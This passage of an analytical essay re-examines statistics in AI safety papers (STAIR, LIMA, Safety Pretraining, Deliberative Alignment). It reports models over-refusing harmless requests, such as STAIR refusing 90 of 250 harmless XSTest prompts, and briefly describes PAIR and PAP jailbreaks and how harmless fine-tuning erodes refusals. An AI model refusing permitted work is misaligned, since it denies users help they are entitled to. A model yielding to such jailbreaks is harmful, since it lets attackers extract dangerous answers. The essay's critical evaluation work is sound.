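| GSM8k | 1,319 | Self-Rewarding, 1,162 | Final STAIR, 1,156 | 6 |

Plain DPO leads on stereotypes by one prompt, and the last two rounds' WildChat scores differ by two prompts. Both gaps are too small to be statistically significant, so the final round brought no measurable gain on WildChat. STAIR's 11.4-point lead over SACPO on WildChat is real, but its size is uncertain. If the two scores are independent, the standard error is at most about 4.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 20.3 points.

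Self-Rewarding's lead of six problems on GSM8k would be significant only if the two models' results differed on those six problems and no others. Each model gets about 160 problems wrong, so their results almost certainly differ on many more, which leaves the comparison unresolved. The Qwen gap on the same test is 31 problems, or 2.4 points. Wang's rule is that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one score, which makes a gap of roughly 1.8 points significant. The Qwen version of STAIR is therefore probably worse at mathematics than the original model with a step-by-step prompt.

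Some percentages don't match any whole-number count, which doesn't by itself indicate an error. Llama's original WildChat score is 47.94%, but the closest count, 105 of 219, rounds to 47.95%. The score is the sum of the full and partial refusal rates, and rounding each rate before adding them would explain the difference.

Three of the Qwen scores on WildChat are further off. The final version's 80.56% does not fit 219 prompts, but it matches 174 out of 216. Perhaps three responses were dropped because the judge, GPT-4, returned no usable verdict. Round 2's 67.90% is within rounding of 148 out of 218. Round 1's 65.19% fits no total between 205 and 219, so it may be a misprint, or more responses may be missing. Averaging over categories of different sizes can also produce percentages that fit no count. Such a number is worth asking the authors about, but it is not evidence of misconduct. These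 oddities don't affect the conclusion for Qwen, because the final version leads the best baseline on WildChat by 14 points.

The published version by Zhang and colleagues gives two AlpacaEval win rates for the final model, 38.66% in the main table and 35.96% in a later table about choosing among several answers. The win rates for STAIR-SFT and round 1 are also lower in the later table, by 1.2 and 1.6 points, but the StrongREJECT scores are identical. A different version of the AlpacaEval judge or different generation settings could explain this. The final model's 2.7-point discrepancy is larger than the 2.4-point gain from round 2 to round 3, so that gain is hard to interpret. The discrepancy is much too small to affect the 12-point lead over Self-Rewarding.

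### The StrongREJECT result

The strongest result in the table is on StrongREJECT, where the final version of STAIR scores 0.8798 and the best baseline, SACPO, scores 0.7264. Each score is an average over two attacks, PAIR and PAP. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the harmful request until it finds a version that works. PAP disguises the request with persuasion, in this case by misrepresenting its purpose.

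Each response gets a grade between 0 and 1, so the usual formula for right-or-wrong answers gives only an upper limit on the standard error. Grades with average p are most spread out when every grade is 0 or 1, in which case their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The standard error therefore cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n).

The value of n comes from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a paper on a competing method, which puts the full StrongREJECT set at 313 prompts. The STAIR scores agree with that. The test's rubric grades each response in steps of one eighth, and the final version's scores of 0.7919 under PAIR and 0.9677 under PAP are what totals of 247.875 and 302.875 out of 313 would give. The upper limits are then:

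- STAIR: √(0.8798 × 0.1202/313) = 0.018
- SACPO: √(0.7264 × 0.2736/313) = 0.025
- the difference, if the scores are independent: √(0.018² + 0.025²) = 0.031

The lead is 0.153, or nearly five standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.21. Pairing the prompts would probably narrow the interval. The calculation does not account for variation between training runs, but the lead is even larger on the Qwen model, 0.8486 against 0.5577.

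*Reasoned Safety Alignment* also reports an independent test of a STAIR model based on Llama, using the unaltered StrongREJECT prompts and seven attacks. With a grader trained for the benchmark, the STAIR model averaged 0.889, compared with 0.583 for the original Llama. Its lowest score was 0.681, under a version of PAIR that adapts to the model it is attacking, where the original Llama scored 0.451. These results support the claim that STAIR makes Llama much harder to jailbreak, but they don't show how far STAIR is ahead of the best alternative, because the test did not include SACPO.

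### The comparison with Claude 3.5

Zhang and colleagues also compare STAIR with commercial models on StrongREJECT. They write that Llama with their training performs comparably to Claude 3.5, the best commercial model they tested, "even surpassing it" with extra search. The search method, beam search, generates several candidates for each reasoning step and keeps those that a separately trained model rates highest.

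| Attack | Claude 3.5 | STAIR | STAIR with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.9129 | 0.7919 | 0.8994 |
| PAP | 0.9589 | 0.9677 | 0.9788 |
| Average | 0.9359 | 0.8798 | 0.9391 |

The claim that STAIR with search surpasses Claude rests on a difference of 0.0032 in their average scores. Claude scores higher under the PAIR attack, and STAIR scores higher under PAP. In points, STAIR's total over both attacks is 587.875 out of 626 and Claude's is 585.875, so two more fully harmful responses from STAIR would have erased its two-point lead.

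The same upper limit as before gives standard errors of 0.0135 for STAIR, 0.0138 for Claude and 0.019 for the difference. The lead is about a sixth of that last figure, and its 95% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.041. The true standard error could be smaller, but it would have to be about twelve times smaller for the lead to be significant. The two models would then need to get nearly the same grade on nearly every prompt, which is very unlikely given their opposite results under the two attacks.

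The search adds its own randomness. Zhang and colleagues produced the main table with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, but ran the search at a temperature of 0.6. A second run on the same prompts could easily change two responses.

The abstract claims, more carefully, that STAIR with search is "comparable to Claude-3.5 against popular jailbreak attacks". This fits the data well, since the two are within about four points of each other even at the widest plausible interval. Matching a leading commercial model of its time on these attacks was a notable result for an 8-billion-parameter model, even though it wasn't ahead. "Comparable" is too generous for STAIR without search, which trails Claude by 0.056, or about 2.4 standard errors even at the upper limit.

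### One benchmark name, two measures

To interpret the tie at 99.00% on XSTest, readers also need to check which prompts were used. XSTest contains harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Many papers use only the harmless ones, to measure over-refusal, but Zhang and colleagues use only the harmful ones and count full and partial refusals as successes. They explain this in an appendix, but the column heading in the main table gives only the benchmark's name.

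Other papers use the same name for quite different numbers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an over-refusal rate on XSTest and treats a fall from 1.6% to 1.1% as an improvement. *STAR-S* (2026) also reports an over-refusal rate, 10.40% for one of its original models. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* subtracts the over-refusal rate from 100% and calls the result over-refusal accuracy, so higher is better again.

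| Paper | Prompts | Score | Better | Score of a model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | harmful | share refused | higher | 100%, the best possible |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | harmless | share refused | lower | 100%, the worst possible |
| *STAR-S* | harmless | share refused | lower | 100%, the worst possible |
| *Reasoned Safety Alignment* | harmless | share not refused | higher | 0%, the worst possible |

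An arrow in the column heading does not show which behavior the score measures, because higher is better in both the top and bottom rows. On XSTest, the best Llama-based model in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* scores 99.20% because it refused only 2 of 250 harmless prompts, while STAIR scores 99.00% because it refused 198 of 200 harmful ones. Anyone who copied both numbers into one table would be comparing unrelated abilities.

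*Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that its STAIR model scored 64.00% on the harmless half of XSTest, against 93.60% for the original Llama. That means STAIR refused 90 of the 250 harmless prompts, while the original model refused 16. None of the ten columns in STAIR's main table directly measures how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's very low InfoFlow score, 0.0503, partly to refusals of harmless questions about privacy. STAIR's much smaller decline in that column over the three rounds could have the same cause, but the table alone is not enough to confirm it.

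Some evidence on over-refusal favours STAIR. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), which proposes another competing defence, tested several methods on ordinary harmless tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, STAIR had the lowest refusal rate of the defences compared, 5.93%, while the paper's own method refused 6.89%. This is compatible with the XSTest result because XSTest's harmless prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones, unlike most everyday requests. A user who mainly wants help with ordinary tasks might never notice the over-refusal, but someone who often asks about medicines, weapons in history or computer security might run into it regularly.

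## LIMA and Safety Pretraining: ties and starting levels in headline claims

A summary sentence can overstate an experiment's result even when every number in it is correct. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted ties in favour of its own model. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) called an increase in harmful answers marginal, although it was small only compared with the much larger increase in another model.

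### How LIMA's 43% arises

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hypothesized that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach it how a good answer looks. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and called the result LIMA.

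Zhou and colleagues then collected one response to each of 300 test prompts from LIMA and from each of five other models. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses and chose whether the first was significantly better, the second was significantly better, or neither was. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases".

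LIMA's responses were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which consists of 18% wins and 25% ties. GPT-4 won the other 57%. If ties are counted the same way for GPT-4, its responses were equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could think the contest was close, when LIMA lost about three times as often as it won.

The two figures add up to 125% because each includes the ties, so 50% is not the break-even point. If two equally good models tie on a quarter of the prompts, each is equivalent or preferred on 62.5%. In general, the break-even point is 50% plus half the share of ties. The abstract also reports 58% against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. This is below the break-even point of 62.5% despite being more than half, so Bard won more often than LIMA. Zhou and colleagues are clearer in the results section,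 where they give Bard's 42% win rate next to the 58%.

"Equivalent" is also too strong a word for these ties. A worker who slightly preferred GPT-4's response had no way to record that except by choosing "neither is significantly better". (The word "significantly" has its everyday meaning here, not the statistical one.)

The table shows all five comparisons. Alpaca is another fine-tuned version of LLaMa, and DaVinci003 is an older OpenAI model.

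| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA's share, ties as wins | Ties dropped | Ties halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24.0% | 30.5% |

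### When each way of counting ties is fair

Counting ties as wins is fair if the question is whether one model could replace another without a noticeable loss. That might matter to someone who could run LIMA much more cheaply than GPT-4. The natural wording is then "no worse than GPT-4 on 43% of prompts", and the same sentence should include the 57% of prompts on which LIMA was noticeably worse.

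Without ties, LIMA's win rate against GPT-4 is 18/(18 + 57), or 24%. This is how often LIMA won when the judges saw a clear difference. It is a fair summary if the share of ties appears beside it. Otherwise, a model with three wins, one loss and 296 ties could be advertised as winning 75% of the time.

Counting each tie as half a win gives LIMA 18 + 25/2, or 30.5%, which is what it would score on average if a coin toss settled each tie. Every prompt still counts, and 50% is again the break-even point. This method works well for ranking many models, where some pairs tie more often than others. But a judge who calls many ties pulls every score towards 50%. The coin toss is also generous to the weaker model, since a judge who had to choose would probably lean towards the model that usually wins.

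*MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, uses a fourth method. Its author assumes that the strength of a judge's preference follows a bell curve and that judges call a tie when the preference falls in a band around zero. The author uses the wins and losses to locate the curve's centre, and from that estimates how often LIMA would win if judges had to choose. Against GPT-4, the estimate is 29%. The post describes these estimates as "eliminating ties", which a reader could easily mistake for discarding the ties.

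The last three methods always put the same model ahead, because each gives the model with more wins a score above 50%. Only counting ties as wins can put both models above 50%, as it does for LIMA (58%) and Bard (67%).

### Which of LIMA's results are clear

Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA outperforms DaVinci003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more elaborate method that rewards responses people prefer. Readers can check this claim with a sign test, which works like McNemar's test, with wins and losses as the two counts and ties left out.

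On 300 prompts, 44% and 35% are about 132 wins and 105 losses. The difference of 27, divided by √237, is 1.75, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. For Bard, the counts are 99 wins and 126 losses, and 27/√225 is 1.80, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. An exact coin-toss calculation gives slightly higher p-values, 0.09 and 0.08.

These counts come from rounded percentages, so 44% could also mean 131 or 133 wins. But even the most lopsided counts that fit the percentages leave both p-values above 0.05. LIMA leads DaVinci003 by nine points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 19, and Bard leads LIMA by nearly the same margin, so both comparisons are unresolved. The other three are clear, since LIMA beat Alpaca and lost to Claude and GPT-4 by more than five standard errors each.

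The win over Alpaca is also the best evidence for the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned both models from the same LLaMa, using 52,000 examples for Alpaca and 1,000 for LIMA, so the difference in results must come from the fine-tuning. LIMA won by two to one with fewer but better examples. The other four opponents also had different pretraining, so LIMA's results against them can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

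The results are less certain than the intervals suggest because the authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. One group wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but the authors acknowledge "significant contact between the groups". This may have made the test more like LIMA's training data and improved LIMA's results by an unknown amount.

The agreement between judges is also harder to interpret than it looks. LIMA reports 82% agreement between crowd workers on a sample of 50 comparisons. It gives a full point when two judges agree and half a point when exactly one of them calls a tie. A judge who called every comparison a tie would therefore score a little over 60% against a colleague who called ties about a quarter of the time. The 82% reflects real agreement, but the scale effectively starts at about 60%.

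GPT-4 also judged the responses, using the same instructions as the crowd workers, with largely the same results. It preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time, compared with 18% for the human judges.

### LIMA's safety check

LIMA's training data included only 13 examples about harmful or sensitive requests. Zhou and colleagues examined the model's responses to 30 sensitive prompts from the test set and judged 24 of them (80%) safe. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to six of those. The interval for that result runs from 31% to 83%, which leaves the true rate very uncertain.

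The larger problem is that the LIMA paper tested no other model on these prompts, so a reader can't tell whether 80% reflects safe behaviour or easy prompts. The check does show that 13 examples did not make LIMA reliably safe. In one case the user wanted to drug a neighbour's dog, and LIMA recommended a drug.

### The critique and the replies

*MetaAI* calls the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading" and objects, among other things, to lumping ties together with wins. Its other complaints are about what the experiment measured. Zhou and colleagues relied on human preferences and ran none of the standard benchmarks. *MetaAI* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to prevent harmful or false answers, and that a test of which answer people prefer could miss this effect. It adds that people who write their own safety prompts learn little from failing to break their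 own model, and that running the same prompts on the other models would have taken a few hours at most.

One commenter objected that MMLU, a general-knowledge test the critic had suggested, measures ability, which alignment training is unlikely to improve. The critic agreed and said MMLU was only an example of using a standard test. Another commenter called the critique "a bit overstated" and said human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. They also noted that GPT-4 was the best model available, so competing with it was a much harder test than competing with models of similar size or cost.

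Both defences have merit. Human judges were a reasonable choice for open-ended requests such as travel plans and advice, and winning 18% of comparisons against GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, was impressive for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. But neither defence justifies the way the abstract counts ties. "Preferred in 18% of cases, with no clear difference in another 25%" would have been a good result to report against such a strong model.

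The commenters also disagreed about the hypothesis. The critic doubted that a small set of examples could rule out harmful responses, and a reader replied that the hypothesis didn't include that claim. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" when they wrote that a small set could sufficiently tune a model. LIMA would meet a standard of 80% safe responses but would clearly fail a near-perfect one, even with the widest plausible interval.

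### A "marginal" increase in Safety Pretraining

The LIMA claim is hard to judge without the opponent's share, as is a claim about change without the starting level. *Safety Pretraining* has several possible starting levels.

Maini and colleagues tried to make a model safe from the beginning instead of correcting it afterwards. They scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote moderately harmful passages with explanations of the risks. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a tag into harmful text so that the model would learn to recognise it. When the model writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam follows several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

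Maini and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way and a standard model on ordinary web data. They then instruction-tuned both models on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8k's mathematics problems. These are harmless, but earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

In the section on robustness, Maini and colleagues write that the safety-pretrained models showed "only a marginal increase" in attack success rate after this last step, with the standard models "nearly quadrupling" theirs. They refer to a chart that gives these rates.

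| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Neither description fits. The standard model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24, not four. The share of requests that the safety-pretrained model answered harmfully rose from about one in 140 to almost one in four. With SafeBeam, it rose from none to one in twelve. The SafeBeam result is much better than the standard model's, but few people would call the increase marginal.

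"Nearly quadrupling" may have come from a different comparison. After pretraining, the standard model's rate was 3.8 times that of the SafeBeam version. In another of the paper's experiments, tagging harmful text during pretraining gave about 8%, while adding the tags only during instruction tuning gave about 30%, almost four times as much. Both are differences between models at the same stage, not changes over time.

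The abstract of Safety Pretraining reports a reduction in attack success "from 38.8% to 8.4%", and Maini and colleagues kept that sentence in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. (The chart has 8.3%.) Both rates were measured after the mathematics fine-tuning, which the abstract doesn't mention. Before that step, the two models' rates were 1.6% and 0.0%. The reduction also combines two changes, since pretraining alone lowered the final rate to 23.0% and SafeBeam lowered it the rest of the way.

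### The dispute over the starting level

*The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a May 2025 post by the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley, brought the paper to a wider audience. It presents safety pretraining as the most effective and least dangerous way to align a model, and suggests that inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goals its developers intended, might be basically solved. RogerDearnaley later said the title was deliberately provocative.

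A critic in the forum's comments called the phrase "only a marginal increase" deceptive. Using the rates in the chart, the critic compared each model's final rate with its rate before instruction tuning. The standard model had returned to 88.0% of its original rate, the safety-pretrained model to 79.9%, and the SafeBeam version to 71.6%. In the critic's view, fine-tuning undid most of the safety training in all three models, and the safety-pretrained models ended lower mainly because they had started lower.

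Someone defending the paper agreed that the wording was "debatable, perhaps even unfortunate", but suggested that Maini and colleagues might have meant the absolute increase, which was 8.3 points with SafeBeam and 37.2 for the standard model. They added that safety pretraining with SafeBeam had the lowest rate at every stage, and that this was reason enough to find the paper exciting.

The two sides used the same data to answer different questions.

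| Measure | Question it answers | Standard | Safety pretraining | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | How many more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests follow the fine-tuning? | +37.2 | +22.3 | +8.3 |
| Ratio | How many times as common are harmful answers afterwards? | 24 | 33 | undefined |
| Final level | How often does the model give harmful answers in the end? | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |
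| Share of original rate | How far has the model returned towards its rate before instruction tuning? | 88.0% | 79.9% | 71.6% |

Safety pretraining without SafeBeam did worse than standard pretraining on the ratio, but better on every other measure. The ratio is a poor guide here because the rates after instruction tuning are so close to zero. If the safety-pretrained model had started at 1.0% instead of 0.7%, its ratio would have fallen from 33 to 23, while the absolute change would have been almost the same. With SafeBeam the starting rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

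The final level matters most to someone choosing a model to fine-tune and release, because users will interact with the model in that state. The absolute change is more useful to someone who already has a safe model and wants to know how much harm another round of training might do. The critic's measure is useful for studying the mechanism, specifically whether safety pretraining makes refusals harder to remove.

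One way to quantify the critic's claim is to assume that the safety-pretrained model returned to 88.0% of its original rate, as the standard model did. Its final rate would then have been 25.3%. The actual gap between the two models is 15.8 points, from 38.8% to 23.0%. The lower original rate accounts for 13.5 of those points, and better resistance to fine-tuning accounts for only 2.3. With SafeBeam, the lower original rate accounts for 28.6 points of the 30.5-point gap.

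This split is only approximate. After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave the models harmful texts to complete, because a model without instruction tuning does not respond to requests as an assistant would. At the later stages, they used harmful requests from four standard benchmarks. The 88.0% therefore comes from comparing results on two different tests, and some of the apparent loss or recovery of safety could be due to the change of test.

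Still, the critic was probably right that the lower starting level explains most of the gap. This is less damaging to the paper than it sounds, because Maini and colleagues argue that instruction tuning hides harmful behaviour without removing it, so the underlying model should be safe. If fine-tuning exposes the underlying model, its greater safety is the benefit they were aiming for. The data support that argument, but not the claim that fine-tuning left the safety-pretrained models with almost all of the safety they had after instruction tuning.

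### A second measurement

In October 2026 another group repeated the test on SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues had released. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SafeLM and a standard model the same instruction tuning, then fine-tuned both on GSM8k. They measured attack success on four benchmarks and defined robustness as the absolute change in attack success.

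| Model | Before | After | Absolute change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | +0.64 points | 5.0 |
| Standard | 2.58% | 14.16% | +11.58 points | 5.5 |

SafeLM's increase could fairly have been called "marginal" here. The two models' rates of harmful answers grew by nearly the same ratio, but the absolute increases differ by a factor of 18. The percentages on the separate benchmarks fit test sets of 320, 50, 100 and 520 prompts, so the counts can be recovered. Out of 990 prompts, SafeLM gave 2 harmful answers before fine-tuning and 8 after it, while the standard model went from 17 to 99. SafeLM's ratio is very unstable because it starts from only two answers. One more harmful answer before fine-tuning would have cut it by a third. The difference between 8 and 99 is far too large to be due to chance.

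The rates are much lower than in the original paper, where the standard model reached 38.8%. This may be partly because Shang and colleagues used a different standard model, the published SmolLM2. It scored 49.55% on MMLU after instruction tuning, while SafeLM scored 26.56%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Shang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety pretraining may reduce general ability. But the standard model that Maini and colleagues trained themselves scored only 27.4%, so SafeLM's low score probably comes more from the rest of its pretraining than from the safety data.

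The safety result is also harder to interpret because SafeLM and SmolLM2 differ in more than their safety data. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer competent ones. The original comparison controlled for this better and found a much larger increase for the safety-pretrained model. Both papers found that safety pretraining leaves a model safer after harmless fine-tuning, but their estimates of how much safer differ widely.

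The result also depends on when the safety data are introduced. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compares different starting points in pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the model was safest after the mathematics fine-tuning when the safety data began about 20% of the way through, but with SafeBeam it was safest when they began at the start. The charts for ordinary sampling show the spread over five seeds, but those seeds changed only the sampled answers, so it is unknown how much a second pretraining run would differ.

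A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no loss of helpfulness, although their introduction mentions "modest impacts" from over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that SafeLM was noticeably less helpful on ordinary requests and did much worse at following instructions, and attributes both to severe over-refusal. Sam and colleagues found that adding the safety data early made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests with ordinary sampling, but made them refuse somewhat more often with SafeBeam. SafeBeam also produced the 8.4% in the abstract, so anyone who quotes that figure needs the over-refusal rate for the same version of the model.

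## Deliberative Alignment: a claim to be better on two measures at once

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o1 resisted harmful requests better than other leading models and also refused fewer harmless ones. These two goals usually conflict. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) calls the result "a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals". Under-refusal means answering a request the model should have refused.

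Deliberative alignment, the training method behind the claim, starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. OpenAI gave this model the relevant safety rules with each request, collected its reasoning and answers, and deleted the rules from the requests. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without being given them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another model with access to the rules rated the answers.

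The main evidence is a chart with a point for each model. One axis shows how well the model withstands jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, and the other shows how many of XSTest's harmless prompts it answers. The best position is the top right corner.

### What the claim requires

A new model is a Pareto improvement over an old one on two measures if it is better on at least one and no worse on the other. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that o1 is better on both.

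The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other. Being on the frontier is much easier than achieving a Pareto improvement. A model that refuses every request is on it unless another model is equally safe and refuses less. In the comparison from *The Safety Operator*, all three versions of the model are on the frontier, including the one with no safety instruction. So when *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that its method "achieves the Pareto frontier", readers still need to ask which competitors it beats on both measures. The abstract of *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, also uses the frontier wording, but adds that robustness rises while over-refusal falls.

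OpenAI's claim holds only if both differences are real. If o1 were safer but refused more harmless requests, it might just be more cautious, and a competitor could match its safety by making its own model more cautious too.

Each difference therefore has to pass its own significance test. Testing each at the 5% level is strict enough, because if the combined claim is false, at least one of the differences isn't real, and that one has at most a 5% chance of passing. But requiring both to pass makes real improvements easier to miss. If each test detects a real difference 80% of the time, and the two are independent, both differences will pass only 64% of the time.

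A model's position on the chart is weaker evidence than it looks. If four models were equally good and their scores on the two tests were unrelated, there would still be a one in four chance that the same model came first on both.

### The two tests

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICML 2026) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges make safety results hard to compare. It uses the chart as a case study. Beyer and colleagues estimated the scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by counting pixels on the chart, then ran a z-test on each measure.

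A z-test divides the difference between two scores by its standard error, and a result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error comes from the two models' combined success rate p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n)).

On XSTest, the two models together answered 454 of 500 prompts, so the pooled rate is 0.908 and the standard error of the difference is √(0.908 × 0.092 × 2/250) = 0.0259. The lead of 0.04 is 1.55 times the standard error.

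| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lead | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 points | 2.90 | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4.0 points | 1.55 | 0.12 |

The lead is significant on StrongREJECT but not on XSTest. Beyer and colleagues conclude that these two datasets alone cannot support the claim of a Pareto improvement.

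The 95% interval for o1's lead over Claude on XSTest runs from −1.1 to 9.1 points, so o1 probably refuses at most about one percentage point more harmless prompts than Claude. If the StrongREJECT result holds, someone who considers one point negligible could fairly make the weaker claim that o1 was safer without meaningfully more over-refusal.

The error bars on OpenAI's chart make the lead look more certain than it is. OpenAI computed them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test results at random many times and measuring how much the average moves. Each bar shows one standard deviation of those averages, or about one standard error. By the usual formula, the XSTest bars would run from 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude. These bars would not touch, even though the difference is not significant. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, concluded from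 the chart that o1 was "doing substantially better than the competition".

### How close the XSTest result is

Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the scores from a picture, and a difference of a few prompts could change whether o1's lead is significant. They report that their estimates agree well with the o1 scores that Guan and colleagues print elsewhere in the paper. But OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published two weeks before the announcement, gives o1 0.94 on XSTest, which would be 235 prompts instead of 232. With 235 for o1 and 222 for Claude, the lead is significant (z = 2.07, p = 0.04). With 234, which also rounds to 0.94, it is not (z = 1.89). The system card has no score for Claude, so this calculation mixes results from two documents and may not be valid.

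The z-test also treats the scores as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test could find the difference significant, depending on how many prompts both models refused. By the estimated counts, o1 refused 18 prompts and Claude refused 28. If they had 13 refusals in common, McNemar's statistic would be 81/20, or 4.05, which is significant, but with 12 in common it would fall to 81/22, or 3.7, which is not significant.

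If the refusals were unrelated, they would overlap on only about two prompts. But 13 shared refusals would mean a correlation of 0.54, well within the range Anthropic gives for leading models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which side of the threshold the result falls on without the individual answers.

The StrongREJECT counts are also a simplification. The chart's measure, goodness@0.1, is the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, according to the system card. The 274 is therefore an average converted to a count, not the number of prompts that o1 handled safely. This probably doesn't weaken the result because, as with STAIR's graded scores, the standard error is if anything too large.

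### The internal datasets

Beyer and colleagues write that Deliberative Alignment's findings "remain sound and well-supported", but only because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outsiders cannot rerun those tests, because OpenAI has not released the prompts.

The system card includes some of this evidence. It compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, and an automated judge scores the answers. Higher is better in every row.

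| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal test (internal) | share of answers not unsafe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Standard refusal test (internal) | share of harmless requests answered | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Challenging refusal test (internal) | share of answers not unsafe | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| WildChat, toxic conversations | share of answers not unsafe | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | share of harmless requests answered | 0.924 | 0.94 |
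| Refusal test with images (internal) | share of answers not unsafe | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Refusal test with images (internal) | share of harmless requests answered | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The safety gain on the challenging test is very large, but the over-refusal gains on text are much smaller. On XSTest, o1 leads GPT-4o by about four prompts out of 250 (z = 0.7), which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The two-point lead on the standard test would need about 1,400 harmless prompts to be statistically significant if the scores were independent.

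With images, o1 answers twice as many harmless requests as GPT-4o, but its share of unsafe answers is 4%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. That may well be a good trade, but it is not a Pareto improvement. The system card also reports that o1-preview, the early version of o1, answered 97.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so o1 over-refused more than its predecessor on this test.

### What changed when people graded the answers

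The 8.6-point lead on StrongREJECT comes from an automated judge. Guan and colleagues also had people check the jailbreak results, and they report those scores in an appendix. According to Beyer and colleagues, the human-verified scores are 0.92 for o1 and 0.90 for Claude.

| Who judged | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lead | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 0.875 | 0.789 | 8.6 points | 2.90 | 0.004 |
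| People | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 points | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Both models were safer than the automated judge had indicated, but the correction was 11.1 points for Claude and only 4.5 for o1. That difference accounts for about three quarters of o1's original lead. The remaining two points are not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 6.5 points, assuming that people graded all 313 prompts for each model, as Beyer and colleagues do in their test. Public data therefore do not establish either half of the claim against Claude when people do the grading.

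We can estimate the judge's bias by assuming that the human graders were right and that the automated judge caught every harmful answer. The judge would then have to flag 12% of Claude's safe answers as harmful to lower Claude's score from a true 0.90 to 0.789. The same calculation gives only 5% for o1. If the judge also missed some harmful answers, it must have flagged even more safe ones.

More test prompts would shrink the standard error but not the bias, so a larger test with the same judge would give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference. StrongREJECT's scoring may make the bias worse, because goodness@0.1 counts only the most successful attacks on each prompt and so tends to select answers that the judge has wrongly flagged.

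The same thing happens whenever an attacker makes many attempts and one success is enough. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, 60 safe answers to the same request have a 45% chance of producing at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend that papers on such attacks account for the judge's false alarms.

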